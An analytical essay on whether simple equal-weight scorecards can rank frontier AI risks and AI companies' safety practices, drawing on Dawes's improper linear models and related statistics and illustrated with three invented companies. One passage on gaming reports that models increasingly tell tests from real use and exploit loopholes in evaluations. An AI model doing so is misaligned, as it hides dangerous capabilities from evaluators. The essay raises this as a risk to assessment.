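# Can simple equal-weight scorecards rank frontier AI risks and AI companies' safety practices?

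## What is a unit-weighted scorecard, and what would make its ranking reliable?

To rank things with a unit-weighted scorecard, someone measures several features of each, puts the measurements on a common scale, adds them with equal weight and sorts by the total. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that these simple sums predict outcomes such as students' later success better than expert judgement does, and often about as well as a statistical formula fitted to past cases. The columnist Tim Harford argues in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) that the method is a surprisingly strong baseline, though not always the best choice.

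Researchers and campaigners now rate and rank frontier AI as well. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a China-based international organisation, defines frontier AI as the most capable models of the day, general or specialised, together with the agents and robots that run on them. The definition sets no fixed threshold of computing power, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. A scorecard appeals here for the same reason it appealed to Dawes. There are many relevant facts, they come in units that can't be compared, and people are bad at combining such facts in their heads.

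### A scorecard for three invented companies

This example uses three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and four indicators, which are the items a scorecard measures. The indicators resemble items in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, rates nine real AI companies.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Mean | Standard deviation |
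|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of outside testing before release | 26 | 15 | 13 | 18 | 7 |
| Top reward for reporting a flaw (US dollars) | 15,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Protections in the whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful requests that the model obeys (%) | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Standardising rescales the indicators to the same mean and spread, so that none counts for more only because of its units. For each indicator, this means subtracting the mean of the three companies from each company's value and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the companies differ. (The standard deviations here use the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of cases.) Alder's 26 days of testing become (26 − 18) / 7, or +1.14. A higher number is supposed to be safer on the first three indicators but is worse on the last,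 so the last indicator's sign has to change before the scores are added.

| Standardised indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | +1.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| Reward for flaws | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Whistleblowing policy | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful requests, sign reversed | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **+1.14** | **+0.57** | **−1.71** |

With standardised figures, Alder comes first, Birch second and Cedar last. Adding the first three raw figures and subtracting the fourth reverses the order, with Cedar at 35,009, Birch at 25,019 and Alder at 15,029. This happens because the rewards run into tens of thousands of dollars and far outweigh the other figures. With the rewards in thousands of dollars, all three companies tie at 44.

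Dawes called equal weighting without this step "nonsensical". His example was US university admissions, where viable applicants scored between 500 and 800 on the entrance test and had undergraduate grades between 3.0 and 4.0. One applicant has a test score of 750 and grades of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers ranks applicants by their test scores.

Getting an indicator's direction wrong also distorts the ranking. If the scorecard's builder forgets to reverse the sign on harmful requests, Birch, whose model obeys the fewest, drops from second place to last. The statistician Mazziotta (2024) describes this stage as both removing the units and making every indicator point the same way as the thing being measured.

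Other common scales can produce different rankings. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country indices, lists nine. One rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1, and on the invented data it gives the same order as before. Another replaces the figures with ranks and produces a tie between Alder and Birch, because ranks show that Alder tests for longer than Birch but not that the gap is eleven days, compared with two days between Birch and Cedar. However, the OECD notes that a single extreme value cannot distort ranks.

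Standardised scores also depend on which other companies are in the group. If we add a fourth company, Dogwood, which is exactly average on three indicators but lets outsiders test for 90 days, the spread on testing grows fivefold and Alder's lead on that indicator becomes very small. Birch then overtakes Alder in the overall ranking, even though neither company has changed its practices.

Alder leads the original table even though it pays the smallest rewards, because its long testing and its whistleblowing policy make up for them. Any rule that adds up scores is compensatory, meaning that high scores on some items can offset low scores on others. A scorecard builder who thinks that nothing can make up for a model that obeys 8% of harmful requests needs a different rule, such as a minimum that each company must reach.

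One company dominates another when it scores higher on every indicator, and the choice of weights then cannot change their order. Birch beats Cedar on everything except the reward for flaws. If Cedar had offered only 20,000 dollars, Birch would have led on all four indicators and ranked above Cedar under any set of positive weights. Dominance is the safest kind of ranking a scorecard can give, but it tends to be rare when there are many indicators.

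### Where the weights come from

Any scorecard of this family has the form

total = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

where each z is a standardised indicator and each w is its weight. Unit weights set every w to 1. The alternative is to estimate the weights from a criterion, the outcome that the builder wants the score to predict. For the invented companies the criterion might be the harm their models cause over the next ten years. Given enough past cases in which someone had recorded both the indicators and the harm, a regression would find the weights that bring the total closest to the record. This is a fitted model; Dawes called it a proper linear model. An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights come from anywhere else: from intuition, from a random draw, or from the decision to make them all equal.

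Fitted weights always look good on the cases used to fit them, so the fair test is cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on some cases and checking them on others. The invented data has too few companies even to fit the weights. With three companies and four weights, many different sets of weights would match any outcome perfectly. The same is true of the Future of Life Institute's index, which has nine companies and 37 indicators. A shortage of cases is one of the situations for which Dawes recommended equal weights.

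Equal weights are still weights, however. The OECD warns that they can hide the lack of any empirical basis for the choice.

### Reliability and validity

In everyday speech, a reliable ranking is one that people can trust, but statisticians split that idea into reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a score stays the same when other raters repeat the scoring or the builder makes slightly different choices. Validity is how far the score tracks the criterion. For example, listing the companies alphabetically would be perfectly reliable and would happen to reproduce the ranking above, but it wouldn't be a valid measure of safety.

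Dawes reported both reliability and validity in a study of 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon. Several faculty members rated most of the students. Differences between students accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the ratings, which is a measure of reliability, and disagreement over the same student accounted for the rest. The admissions committee's earlier opinions had low validity, correlating only 0.19 with those faculty ratings. Dawes could calculate this correlation for just 23 of the students because the committee's rating scale had changed slightly from year to year.

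The OECD's handbook also treats the two checks as separate steps. It advises builders to vary the indicators, scaling and weights to see how far the ranking moves, and then to compare the index with an outside measure. In its worked example, an index of technological achievement accounts for 47% of the variation in income per head among the OECD countries in the sample. This is far from proof that the index is valid, since rich countries may simply buy more technology, but it is a test that the index could have failed.

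### Three uses in frontier AI

Scorecards could do three jobs in this field, and they differ in what gets the score and in what sort of answer comes out.

A scorecard that ranks risks gives a score to each kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight kinds, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and effects on the labour market. A government with limited money wants to know which to deal with first. The World Internet Conference sorts risk situations by urgency and by potential consequences, but only in words, with no numerical thresholds for either.

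When a scorecard rates companies, each score summarises one company's safety practices, as in the invented example. Customers, investors and regulators might use the scores to compare developers, and a company might use its own to find weaknesses.

The remaining job is to decide when a model's capabilities are dangerous. AI companies decide this under their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is a set of protocols for severe risks that may arise from the "high-impact capabilities" of its models.

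Under such a framework, the developer usually identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds for them, tests whether a model has reached a threshold, and adds safeguards if it has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these steps in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Some policies also commit the company to stop deploying a model if a capability of concern emerges before the company is ready for it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' documents. A dangerous-capability threshold is therefore a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt to deployment. The forum concedes in an earlier brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), that capabilities are only an "indirect proxy for risk".

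Dawes's defense of correlation as a measure of success applies fairly well to ranking risks and companies, but not to setting thresholds. Critics objected that correlation ignores how bad each kind of mistake is. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. For example, a department with a limited number of places wants the best applicants it can get, so it only needs a good ranking. But a threshold is used to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, regardless of how it compares with its rivals.

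### The missing outcome

Dawes could show that equal weights did well because every comparison of methods he tabulated had a known right answer. The psychiatric patients had a later diagnosis, the students had grades or faculty ratings, and in one laboratory experiment the researchers had assigned the true values themselves.

No such record exists for the worst harms that AI scorecards cover, because those catastrophes have not occurred. The World Internet Conference finds that their likelihood and triggering conditions "remain uncertain", and that the evidence comes mainly from tests of models and expert assessments. Bengio and colleagues similarly describe the evidence on future risks as a mixture of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

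Harms short of catastrophe are common. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD monitor that recorded roughly 4,600 media-reported AI incidents and hazards in 2025, up from about 2,700 in 2024, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. A score meant to predict fraud or faulty products could be tested against these counts, though they measure news coverage, which can grow faster than the harm itself. We can't tell from these counts whether a company with few such incidents is also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

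Dawes considered outcomes that nobody can measure. He wrote that admissions committees would really like to predict "professional self-actualization", which had no precise definition and would take at least twenty years to show itself. He thought an equal-weight sum was sensible even then, provided people knew whether a higher score on each indicator predicted a better or worse outcome. When critics said that a long-range criterion might give different results, he answered that they had failed to produce an example in 25 years.

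That answer is reasonable for students, since early grades and a later career are at least related, and a researcher who waited long enough could check the connection. It is weaker for AI catastrophes, because nobody has an early outcome that is known to be connected with a later catastrophe. Dawes's other example is closer to the AI case. The Denver police and their critics could not agree on how to weigh three properties of a new bullet, so two researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that all parties accepted. Equal weights were useful for settling that dispute, but the parties' agreement is not evidence of validity.

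### What a carry-over would need

Without outcomes to check it against, an AI scorecard can be justified only by reasons to think it resembles the scorecards that worked. Four conditions matter most for judging that resemblance.

Each indicator has to be valid, meaning that it has some real connection to the harm, and equal weighting doesn't ensure this. As Harford puts it, the expertise is "smuggled into the choice of variables", and monthly rainfall in Nigeria would predict marital happiness poorly at any weight. In AI, what companies disclose limits the choice of indicators. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish it.

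Someone must also know in which direction to score each indicator. Technically, each indicator must be conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value goes with more of the outcome whatever the values of the other indicators. The number of days of outside testing probably meets this requirement. The number of incidents a company reports may well not, because a long list could be a sign of honesty if the company publishes everything, but could mean that problems had become too bad to hide if the company is secretive.

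The loss from wrong weights must also be tolerable. Doubling the weight on rewards for flaws puts Birch ahead of Alder, by 0.57 to 0.14. Dawes found that such changes usually make little difference to how well a score predicts over a large group, but even when the average loss is small, the score can put the wrong company first among three. How much that matters depends on the use. Ranking two companies in the wrong order is a nuisance, but if an error puts a dangerous model on the wrong side of a threshold, the model is released without the safeguards it needs.

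Finally, the subjects must not game the score, that is, raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure. Suppose Cedar's lawyers rewrite its whistleblowing policy to contain all ten protections, but nothing else at the company changes. When the scores are standardised again, Cedar moves from last place to first, with 0.29 against 0.14 for Alder and −0.43 for Birch. The models can cause a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

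## Why do equal weights often predict as well as fitted ones?

Dawes based much of his argument on five comparisons that he and Corrigan first published in 1974. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and the outcome, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What was predicted | Cases | Indicators | Human judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated | Fitted weights, same cases |
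|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 90 students | 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | the same 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students (23 for the judges) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
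| Values of ellipses | laboratory task | 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none | 0.97 |

Twenty-nine clinical psychologists tried to predict patients' later diagnoses from their 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The indicators for the grades included test results, college marks and personality ratings. The faculty ratings come from the Oregon admissions study, where the indicators were an entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. In the laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and shade.

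Equal weights beat the average judge in every row, but their record against fitted weights is more mixed. The fair comparison is with the cross-validated column, where equal weights do better by 0.10 on faculty ratings and 0.03 on grades, and worse by 0.12 on the psychiatric patients. This comparison covers three data sets, because both rows on grades concern the same 90 students and the ellipses have no cross-validated figure.

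Only five of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights on the patients, and none did better than the fitted formula. Dawes gave these figures in reply to critics who suspected that the averages hid some outstanding judges. None of the Illinois students who predicted grades did better than equal weights.

Dawes and Corrigan fixed the direction of each indicator in advance, drew the size of each weight at random, and repeated this 10,000 times for each data set. The resulting formulas matched or beat the average judge, and reached between 81% and 88% of the correlation of equal weights. Dawes also tried formulas that imitated the judges' own weighting. These did better than the judges, since a formula treats the same case the same way every time, but in most rows of the table they did no better than random weights. The judges' knowledge beyond the direction of each indicator therefore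 seems to have added little.

None of these predictions about people was very accurate. One dean objected that the admissions formula's correlation with later ratings was only 0.4 and the committee's was 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that accounting for 16% of the variation (the square of 0.4) was better than accounting for 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable at all.

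### Formulas against experts

There is much more evidence on how formal rules compare with expert judgement than on how equal weights compare with fitted ones. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in a 1954 book, and *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour. On average, formal rules were about 10% more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to a draw. The experts' experience made no consistent difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material.

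This is good evidence for using some formal rule, but it doesn't favour equal weights over fitted ones, because formal rules include statistical models with fitted weights.

Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. His best example is a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the skill lies in picking the right variables, after which it is enough to add them up.

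### The cost of estimating weights

Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because they aren't estimated from outcome data and so have no sampling error. A different sample of students would have produced different fitted weights, so a fitted formula partly reflects accidents in the original sample. But equal weights are biased if the true weights differ from one another, and adding more cases doesn't reduce that bias.

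The idea is older than Dawes. De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019), in *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, trace it to psychologists of the 1920s and 1930s, one of whom wrote that "weighting is not worth the trouble". They credit Richard Darlington with first analysing it as a trade between bias and variance, in 1978. Take one indicator with true weight β and estimated weight b, and multiply the estimate by a number s between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is then

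s² × (variance of b) + (1 − s)² × β²

where the left-hand term is sampling error and the right-hand term is bias. The best s is always below 1, so the ordinary estimate is never the best one. With n cases and a true correlation of r between indicator and outcome, Darlington found

best s = 1 / (1 + [(1 − r²)/r²] / (n − 3)).

For a correlation of 0.3 and 103 cases, the best s is 0.91, so the data can be taken nearly at face value. With nine cases, the number of companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the best s is 0.37.

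The same trade-off explains most of Dawes's table. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per indicator, and the correlation for its fitted weights did not fall on cross-validation. The study of grades had nine students per indicator, and the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.57. For the faculty ratings, Dawes fitted the weights on half the sample, about 18 students per indicator, and the correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.38.

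Dawes's rule of thumb was that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per indicator before they do better than equal ones on new cases. By that rule, an index with 37 indicators would need 555 to 740 companies, each with a recorded outcome.

The number of cases that fitted weights need to match equal ones varies a good deal, as Dawes acknowledged. Suppose four uncorrelated indicators have true weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The best possible formula explains 54% of the variation in the outcome (the sum of the squared weights). Giving all four a weight of 0.35 explains 49%, so equal weighting loses five percentage points however many cases there are. Fitted weights lose roughly the unexplained share times the number of indicators, divided by the number of cases, or 0.46 × 4/n. The two losses are equal at about 37 cases, or nine per indicator. If all the true weights were half as large,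 the outcome would be much harder to predict. Equal weighting would lose only 1.25 points, and fitted weights would need about 277 cases, or 69 per indicator, to match it.

Davis-Stober (2011), in *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares*, gives a general method for determining whether fixed weights, such as equal ones, will predict better than fitted ones, based on the sample size, the amount of noise and how predictable the outcome is. Equal weights suit small samples and outcomes that are hard to predict. Harm from AI fits both descriptions, but the method can't show that the indicators are valid.

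More data may also fail to help if the right weights change over time. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple linear predictor with one that adds curves and interactions learned in one setting. In the simplest case, the additions make predictions worse in a new setting if they carry over at less than half their original strength. The same algebra applies to weights that depart from equal ones. If a regression on last year's AI models gave outside testing extra weight, keeping that extra weight would reduce the error only if at least half of it was still warranted this year. But Lin and colleagues stress that a linear model has no protection when the linear relationship itself changes, so an indicator that stops being related to harm is a problem under equal weights too.

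### Why the total barely moves

Sampling error explains why fitted weights can predict poorly, but to explain why equal weights often predict well, we need some algebra on how far two weighted sums can differ.

Take k standardised indicators, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation r. Let S be their equal-weight sum and W a sum with weights w₁ to wₖ. Each indicator has a correlation of 1 with itself and r with the k − 1 others, which gives

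- covariance of S and W = Σw × (1 + (k − 1)r)
- variance of S = k(1 + (k − 1)r)
- variance of W = (1 − r)Σw² + r(Σw)²

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation between the two sums:

Σw × √(1 + (k − 1)r) / √(k[(1 − r)Σw² + r(Σw)²]).

Suppose four indicators have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights add up to 10 and their squares to 30. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the correlation between the weighted and equal-weight sums is 10/√(4 × 30), or 0.91. If every pair of indicators correlates at 0.5, the correlation between the sums is 10 × √2.5 / √(4 × 65), or 0.98.

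The formula is easier to read after some rearranging. Write c for the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean, which measures how unequal they are. Then

squared correlation = 1 / (1 + c(1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

When r is above zero, adding indicators increases the denominator on the right, and the correlation approaches 1. For 37 indicators that correlate at 0.5, with weights as unequal as in the example, it is 0.997. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a similar result in 1938, showing that with enough positively correlated indicators, almost any set of positive weights gives the same prediction. When the indicators are uncorrelated, k drops out of the formula, so adding more of them doesn't bring the correlation closer to 1.

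We can turn this into a statement about accuracy. The errors of the best linear formula are uncorrelated with every indicator, since otherwise someone could improve the formula. It follows that

validity of equal weights = validity of the best weights × correlation between the two sums.

If the equally weighted sum and the best-weighted sum correlate at 0.98, the equally weighted sum's correlation with the outcome is only 2% below the best achievable. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", because accuracy hardly falls as the weights move away from their best values.

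The flatness varied across his own datasets. Dividing the equal-weight column of his table by the last column gives the correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best-weighted sum. It is 0.87 for grades, 0.89 for faculty ratings and 1.00 for the ellipses, but only 0.74 for the psychiatric patients. The best weights for that questionnaire were far from equal, and 861 patients were enough to estimate them by regression.

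### Wainer's theorem and an arithmetical slip

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, tried to put a general figure on the loss from using equal weights, and concluded that for pure prediction it is "a very rare situation that calls for regression weights which are unequal".

The theorem assumes k standardised, uncorrelated indicators whose true weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Equal weighting replaces each of these weights with 0.5. Using a weight a instead of the true weight β for one indicator increases the mean squared prediction error by (β − a)² times the outcome's variance. The expected increase per indicator, as a share of that variance, is therefore the average squared distance of the true weight from 0.5.

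Wainer integrates the squared distance from 0 to 0.25 and doubles it for the other side, which gives 2 × (0.25)³/3, or 1/96 per indicator. But Wainer doesn't divide by the interval's length, 0.5, to get the average. The correct figure is 1/48, the variance of a uniform variable on that interval. Wainer makes the same mistake in a smaller example in the paper, where a weight ranges between 0.8 and 1 around a true value of 0.9. Wainer gives the expected loss as 0.00067, but it should be 0.0033.

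The conclusion still holds when the loss is doubled. The true weights explain an average of 0.25 + 1/48, or 13/48, of the variance per indicator, and equal weighting loses one thirteenth of that, or about 8%.

The assumptions are a bigger problem. Each indicator explains 13/48 of the variance on average, so four uncorrelated indicators would explain 108%, which is impossible. The theorem therefore describes a typical case only for three indicators or fewer. Wainer also says that the result holds for any interval of the same width. The absolute loss does stay the same, but the share of explained variance lost does not. Equal weighting loses a quarter of the explained variance if the weights range from 0 to 0.5, and all of it if they range from −0.25 to 0.25, where the signs are unknown.

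Under the theorem's assumptions, the expected loss stays at k/48 even when the indicators are correlated, because the errors in different weights are independent and their products average out to zero. Wainer calls it obvious that correlation makes the expected loss smaller, but only the share lost falls, and it does so when the correlations are positive, because the indicators then jointly explain more.

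In the paper's acknowledgements, Wainer noted that Bert Green, whose unpublished work the proof borrows from, had warned against its "extreme stance". In 1978, Laughlin published a comment on the theorem, and Keren and Newman published further considerations on equal weighting. Pruzek and Frederick argued the same year, according to de Rooij and colleagues, that equal weights are beneficial only in very limited situations. Wainer also wrote on the subject again in 1978, and Laughlin's *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression* (1979) notes that this later paper tempered his original view.

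Pruzek and Frederick's position seems more accurate for large samples, where the psychiatric data already went against equal weights. Wainer's position holds up better when there are few cases and the indicators are about equally important.

### When one indicator should count for more

In *Why recognition is rational*, Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010) address whether any weights are better than equal ones when a builder has no outcome data. They assume the builder knows how the indicators correlate with one another but not how they relate to the outcome. They define risk as the expected squared distance between the weights used and the best weights, then look for the fixed weights with the smallest worst-case risk.

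For standardised indicators, the safest fixed weights are those that give the weighted sum the largest possible variance, with the sum of squared weights held constant. These weights form the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. When all pairs of indicators have the same positive correlation, as in the algebra above, the weights are exactly equal.

Equal weights are no longer the safest choice when one indicator is more central than the rest. Suppose one of six indicators correlates at 0.6 with each of the other five, which correlate at only 0.25 with one another. The safest weights are then 0.57 for the central indicator and 0.37 for each of the others. If the other five are uncorrelated with one another, the weights become 0.71 and 0.32. With a hundred uncorrelated indicators around a central one, the central one gets ten times the weight of any other. The central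 indicator needn't be the best predictor of the outcome.

Davis-Stober and colleagues checked whether real data look like this in a well-known task where people judge the size of German cities. Recognition of a city's name correlated at 0.29 on average with nine other facts about the city, such as whether it had a university. Those nine facts correlated at only 0.11 with one another, so recognition deserved extra weight.

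The indicators in an AI index might also be positively correlated. For example, a company with a large safety team may do better on most other indicators. However, 37 indicators have 666 pairwise correlations, and nine companies are far too few to estimate them.

The guarantee, that no other fixed weights have a better worst case, is also weaker than it sounds. In the worst case for equal weights, the positive and negative true weights cancel out, and the equal-weight sum captures none of them. In practice, knowing the signs of the weights rules this case out.

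### Shrinking towards equal weights

A reader of *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post about Dawes's paper, questioned settling for equal weights when, unlike in 1979, anyone can fit a robust model in moments. The reply was that equal weights are useful in a new field that has experts but little data, and that the larger lesson is how badly experts combine information.

Modern methods also allow a compromise between fitted and equal weights. Most of them add a penalty that pulls fitted weights towards zero, which reduces sampling error. De Rooij and colleagues instead pull the weights towards each other. They write each weight as a common part plus a deviation, and penalise only the deviations. Increasing the penalty from zero moves the model from an ordinary regression to an equal-weight sum. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

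They tried this by predicting symptoms of depression from a questionnaire with nine scales for how people cope with bad events. Pulling the weights towards zero gave a mean squared error of 92.16 on held-out cases, and pulling them towards equality gave 88.45, 4% lower. Under a stricter penalty, only two scales kept weights that differed from the rest. Catastrophising had a larger weight and positive reappraisal (looking for the good side of an event) a smaller one. This is one data set and the gain is small, but it shows that a model can start from equal weights and depart from them only where the data justify it.

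Laughlin's Bayesian method works on the same principle. It starts with a prior that the weights are equal and updates it as outcomes come in. This seems the right way to think about fitting weights for AI scorecards. Today there would be no outcomes to update the weights with, at least for catastrophes. If a usable record of lesser harms builds up, a scorecard's builder could gradually move the weights away from equality, without having to choose between equal weights and a full regression.

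### The conditions

Equal weights can be expected to do well when four things are true of the indicators.

- The builder knows the sign of each indicator, given the others. Looking at indicators one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the number of incidents that outsiders report about a company depends equally on real faults and on press attention, and that faults and attention are unrelated. Reports alone then correlate at 0.71 with faults. Subtracting attention, suitably scaled, would recover the faults exactly, even though attention by itself has no correlation with them. A builder who took attention for a warning sign and added it with equal weight would cut the correlation to 0.38. Wainer advises dropping any indicator whose direction is unclear, and warns that cases like this one need separate study.

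- There are no strong interactions, at least none that reverse an indicator's direction. In the ellipse experiment, the true value came from multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products, so each property mattered more when the others were high. Equal weights still correlated at 0.97 with the truth. We can see why by letting each property take the values 1, 2 and 3. More of any property then always raises the total, and a plain sum correlates at 0.98 with the true value. If the values are −1, 0 and 1 instead, more of one property helps in some combinations and hurts in others, and the correlation is exactly zero. Rewards for reporting flaws probably belong to the harmless kind. They achieve little at a company that never fixes the flaws, but they are unlikely to make it more dangerous.

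- The true weights are of similar size, and none of them is close to zero. The forum post suggests that experts help here, because they tend to pick indicators of comparable importance. One commenter thought that irrelevant indicators would simply cancel out, but in fact they dilute the score. Four uncorrelated indicators that each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome give an equal-weight sum that correlates at 0.60. Adding twelve irrelevant ones brings this down to 0.30. A long scorecard is therefore not automatically a safer one.

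- The indicators are not negatively correlated with one another. With the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the earlier example, a common correlation of −0.2 lowers the agreement with the equal-weight sum from 0.91 to 0.79, and one of −0.3 lowers it to 0.53. The three invented companies broke this condition badly. Their scores for whistleblowing were the exact reverse of their scores for rewards, and doubling the weight on rewards was enough to change the winner. Negative correlations are likely whenever companies with limited budgets choose between safety measures, so that money spent on one is missing from another. Unlike the other three conditions, this one can be examined without any record of harm, since it depends only on the scores themselves.

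## Do equal weights still hold up when the outcome is rare?

When only a handful of cases have ended badly, there is too little data to estimate separate weights precisely, which favors equal weights. But there is also too little data to show that the indicators are valid and scored in the right direction, and an equal-weight sum needs that evidence as much as a regression does.

### Events matter more than cases

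When an outcome either happens or doesn't, the information in a data set depends mostly on the smaller group. Suppose a researcher takes an indicator with a standard deviation of 1 and compares its average among companies that caused a catastrophe with its average among those that didn't. The standard error of the difference is

√(1/events + 1/non-events).

With 500 catastrophes and 500 cases without one, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' means is 0.06 standard deviations. With five catastrophes and 995 other cases, it is 0.45, about the same as for 20 cases split evenly. Adding a million more cases without a catastrophe would leave it at 0.45, because almost all of the error comes from having only five catastrophes.

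Dawes's rule of thumb requires 555 to 740 observed outcomes for the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators. With one outcome per company per year, the nine rated companies would take 82 years to supply 740. If each company had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, those outcomes would include about seven catastrophes, or one for every five indicators. If the rule counts only catastrophes, which is closer to what the formula implies, reaching even 555 would take more than 6,000 years.

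Equal weights avoid this problem, but the builder still has to choose the sign of each of the 37 weights, and a short record is unreliable for that too. Suppose companies that cause catastrophes score on average 0.3 standard deviations lower than the others on some safety practice. With k catastrophes and many quiet cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√k, so the data will show the difference in the wrong direction with the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −0.3√k. That probability is 25% after five catastrophes and 5% after 30.

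After five catastrophes, about nine of 37 such indicators would seem to point the wrong way. If the indicators were uncorrelated and equally important, trusting the data and reversing those nine would cut the score's correlation with harm roughly in half. With no catastrophes, each indicator's direction has to come from theory, expert opinion or the record of lesser harms.

### What a quiet record shows

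A record without catastrophes still provides a little information. Suppose the nine companies have each operated for four years, which makes 36 company-years without a catastrophe. If every company has the same yearly probability p of causing one, and the years are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − p)³⁶. That chance falls to 5% when p is 8%, so 8% is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3/n after n cases with no events, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Here it gives 8.3%.

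The record only just rules out a rate of 8%, which would mean about three catastrophes every four years across the nine companies. For a single company with four years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 53%. Lowering the group's bound to 1% would take 299 company-years without a catastrophe, or 33 years for nine companies.

Even these figures are optimistic. Companies copy one another's methods and may share the same flaws, so one company's years aren't independent of another's. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, since today's models can do much that models four years ago couldn't.

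Ranking the companies is harder still, because it requires telling their rates apart. Suppose Alder's true rate is 1% a year and Cedar's is 3%. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.99/0.97, or 1.02. Someone who initially gives the two rates equal odds for a company will be only 52% confident of the lower one after four such years. Rejecting a 3% rate at the usual 5% level takes 99 years without a catastrophe, and Alder has only a 37% chance of going that long without one.

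A conventional significance test of the difference between the two companies, designed to have an 80% chance of detecting it, needs

7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.02² ≈ 765

years of records for each. (The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection.) It would be quicker to divide all nine companies into high scorers and low scorers and compare the two groups. If the groups' rates were 1% and 3%, that would take about 170 years.

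### Tests on less rare outcomes

AI can't supply a test, so the evidence has to come from fields where the bad outcome is uncommon but researchers can still count it. Banking looks like a promising comparison because it has a limited number of very large firms. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) studied 116 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By their definition, 42 failed in the financial crisis that followed and 74 survived.

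The leverage ratio and the risk-based ratio both measure the capital a bank has to absorb losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets and counts every asset equally, while the risk-based ratio gives less weight to assets that regulators consider safer. On a scale where a perfect warning signal scores −0.5 and a useless one scores 0, the leverage ratio scored −0.20 and the risk-based ratio −0.11. At its best cut-off, the leverage ratio flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived.

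This supports simple measures, but it is weak evidence for equal-weight scorecards when the outcome is rare. More than a third of the banks failed, so failure wasn't rare. The weights applied to assets inside a single indicator, and regulators had chosen them without fitting them to failures. When Aikman and colleagues combined several indicators, they compared a regression with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, rather than with an equal-weight sum. They fitted both on a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. The regression did better than the fitted tree with four indicators and worse with three. The test banks also came from the same crisis as the banks used for fitting, and Lin and colleagues warn that such a random split can't show whether a rule will work in a different period.

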